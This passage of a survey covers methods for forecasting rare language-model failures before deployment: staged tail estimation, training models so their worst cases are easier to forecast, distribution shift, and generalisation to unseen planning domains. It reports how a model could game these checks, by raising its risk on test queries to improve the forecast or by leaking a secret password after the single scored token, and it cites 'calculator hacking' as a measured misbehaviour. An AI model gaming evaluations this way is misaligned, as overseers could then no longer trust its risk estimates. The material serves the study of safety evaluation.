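An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves towards the rare output in stages, did best in most comparisons that penalised both errors about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the pairing method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied a staged method to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers estimated the probability of extremely long answers, which waste computing time. Their method keeps the prompts that produce the longest answers, generates variations on them, and repeats this until some answers exceed a chosen length. If each stage keeps the top 10% and a fifth of the prompts produce answers over that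 length after three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. The researchers needed as few as 200 answers for an estimate. But they built their prompts from tokens selected by a mathematical rule, and they warn that the results do not measure how often real users would get such answers.

### Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast

A forecast can be wrong because the test lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum used Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

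No forecasting method can help if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its highest scores easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They then use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

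A model could make its forecasts more accurate by becoming more dangerous, for example by failing more often on the test queries. In one experiment without a safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest failure probability from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore leaves out any part of an update that would improve the forecast by raising a task's risk score.

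The main language-model experiment gave a small model a secret password and told it never to reveal the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making errors about eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret cut the squared error by less than a factor of six, as did correcting its forecasts afterwards with a fitted formula.

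The other main experiment used a reinforcement learning agent that had to reach a goal in a small grid. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. Forecast training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a higher return cut it by a factor of 15. After a fitted correction to the forecasts, the factors rose to 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training. Forecast training also raised the agent's average return by 27%.

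The method also requires developers to score deployment-sized sets of tasks during training, so it makes most sense when they will later need many forecasts from small tests. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, the models stopped giving normal replies because a penalty meant to preserve their behaviour applied to the wrong token. A gentler version avoided this problem and changed the model very little, but it reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2 on those prompts and 4.4 in the password game.

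A model might also learn to do well on the risk score without becoming safer. The password score measured only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 of them leaked the password, and afterwards none did. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they have not tested the method on frontier models.

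### Do future queries resemble past ones?

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, but they note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Testing a forecast on held-out queries does not show whether it would hold after such a change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, used 30% of a set of queries to reliably forecast the risk from the other 70%, but both parts came from the same 309 queries, each in 25 wordings.

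To create a distribution shift, Schwarzer and Niekum put only the mildest kind of password attack in the test and the other kinds in deployment. The untrained model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training removed most of this error, but it used examples of the deployment attacks, which developers would not have if the attacks were new. They also proved that two distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures and still give very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

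Suppose a new kind of query makes up one in 100,000 queries after release and gets a bad answer half the time. It adds only 0.0005 percentage points to the average failure rate, but it causes 5,000 bad answers in a billion queries.

OpenAI tested the assumption on real ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut off past conversations at a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used the replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

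The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a kind of misbehaviour with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and a real rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. To measure how much changes in users' messages contributed to such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from conversations with the earlier GPT-5.2 and from its own later conversations, then compared the results. Most of the largest errors came instead from differences between the simulation and real use, such as tools that behaved unrealistically. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

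For ordinary chat over a few months, past messages were a fairly good guide to future ones. This is less reassuring for agents, because the study excluded OpenAI's coding agent and companies that connect to its models directly, and it simulated only one reply per conversation. An agent's later states depend on how its tools respond, and tool responses were the least realistic part of the simulation.

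The study also could not detect very rare failures. Its threshold for finding a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. The rule of three gives the same limit for 100,000 conversations without a failure. At a billion queries a day, a failure just below that threshold could happen nearly 30,000 times daily.

### New problems and new kinds of problem

Two studies seem to disagree about how well language models handle tasks they were not trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found almost no generalisation gap after reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then tested both on the test problems. On a mathematics benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.04% after training on the training problems and 74.00% after training on the test problems.

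In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to write plans, such as a sequence of moves that delivers some packages. The training covered ten planning *domains*, each with its own objects and rules. After training on example plans, the model solved 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but none of 500 problems in two domains it had never seen.

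Belcamino and colleagues trained another version with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a program that checks whether a plan works. This version solved 78.1% of new problems in the familiar domains but again none in the unfamiliar ones. Its plans for the unfamiliar domains mostly followed the rules, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal.

The results are compatible because "unseen" means different things in the two studies.

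| What is new in the test | Study | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from the same mathematics benchmark | Chen and colleagues | 74.04% correct, with no measurable gap |
| Problems from the same ten planning domains | Belcamino and colleagues | 78.1% valid plans |
| Problems from two new planning domains | Belcamino and colleagues | No valid plans |

New problems from a familiar source resemble new CoinRun levels from the same generator, while the two new planning domains are more like a different game. Chen and colleagues also found large weaknesses when they changed more than the individual problems. Models trained on easy mathematics problems did worse on hard ones, and the gap grew with difficulty. This gap was not visible in the overall average, which was nearly the same for models trained at different difficulty levels.

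A gap near zero does not show that a model has learned a general skill. The model trained on the test problems still got 26% of them wrong, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It already scored 68.8% before any reinforcement learning. The training may mostly have made existing skills more reliable, in which case it would matter little which problems the model practised on.

The failure in the two new domains is also limited evidence. The model was very small by current standards, ten domains may be too few for a model to learn planning in general, and Belcamino and colleagues ran each experiment only once. A larger model with more varied training might do better.

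Still, a test drawn only from familiar kinds of task can miss such a failure completely. Testers can look for such failures by keeping whole domains out of training, as Belcamino and colleagues did, but they can only hold out domains they already know about.
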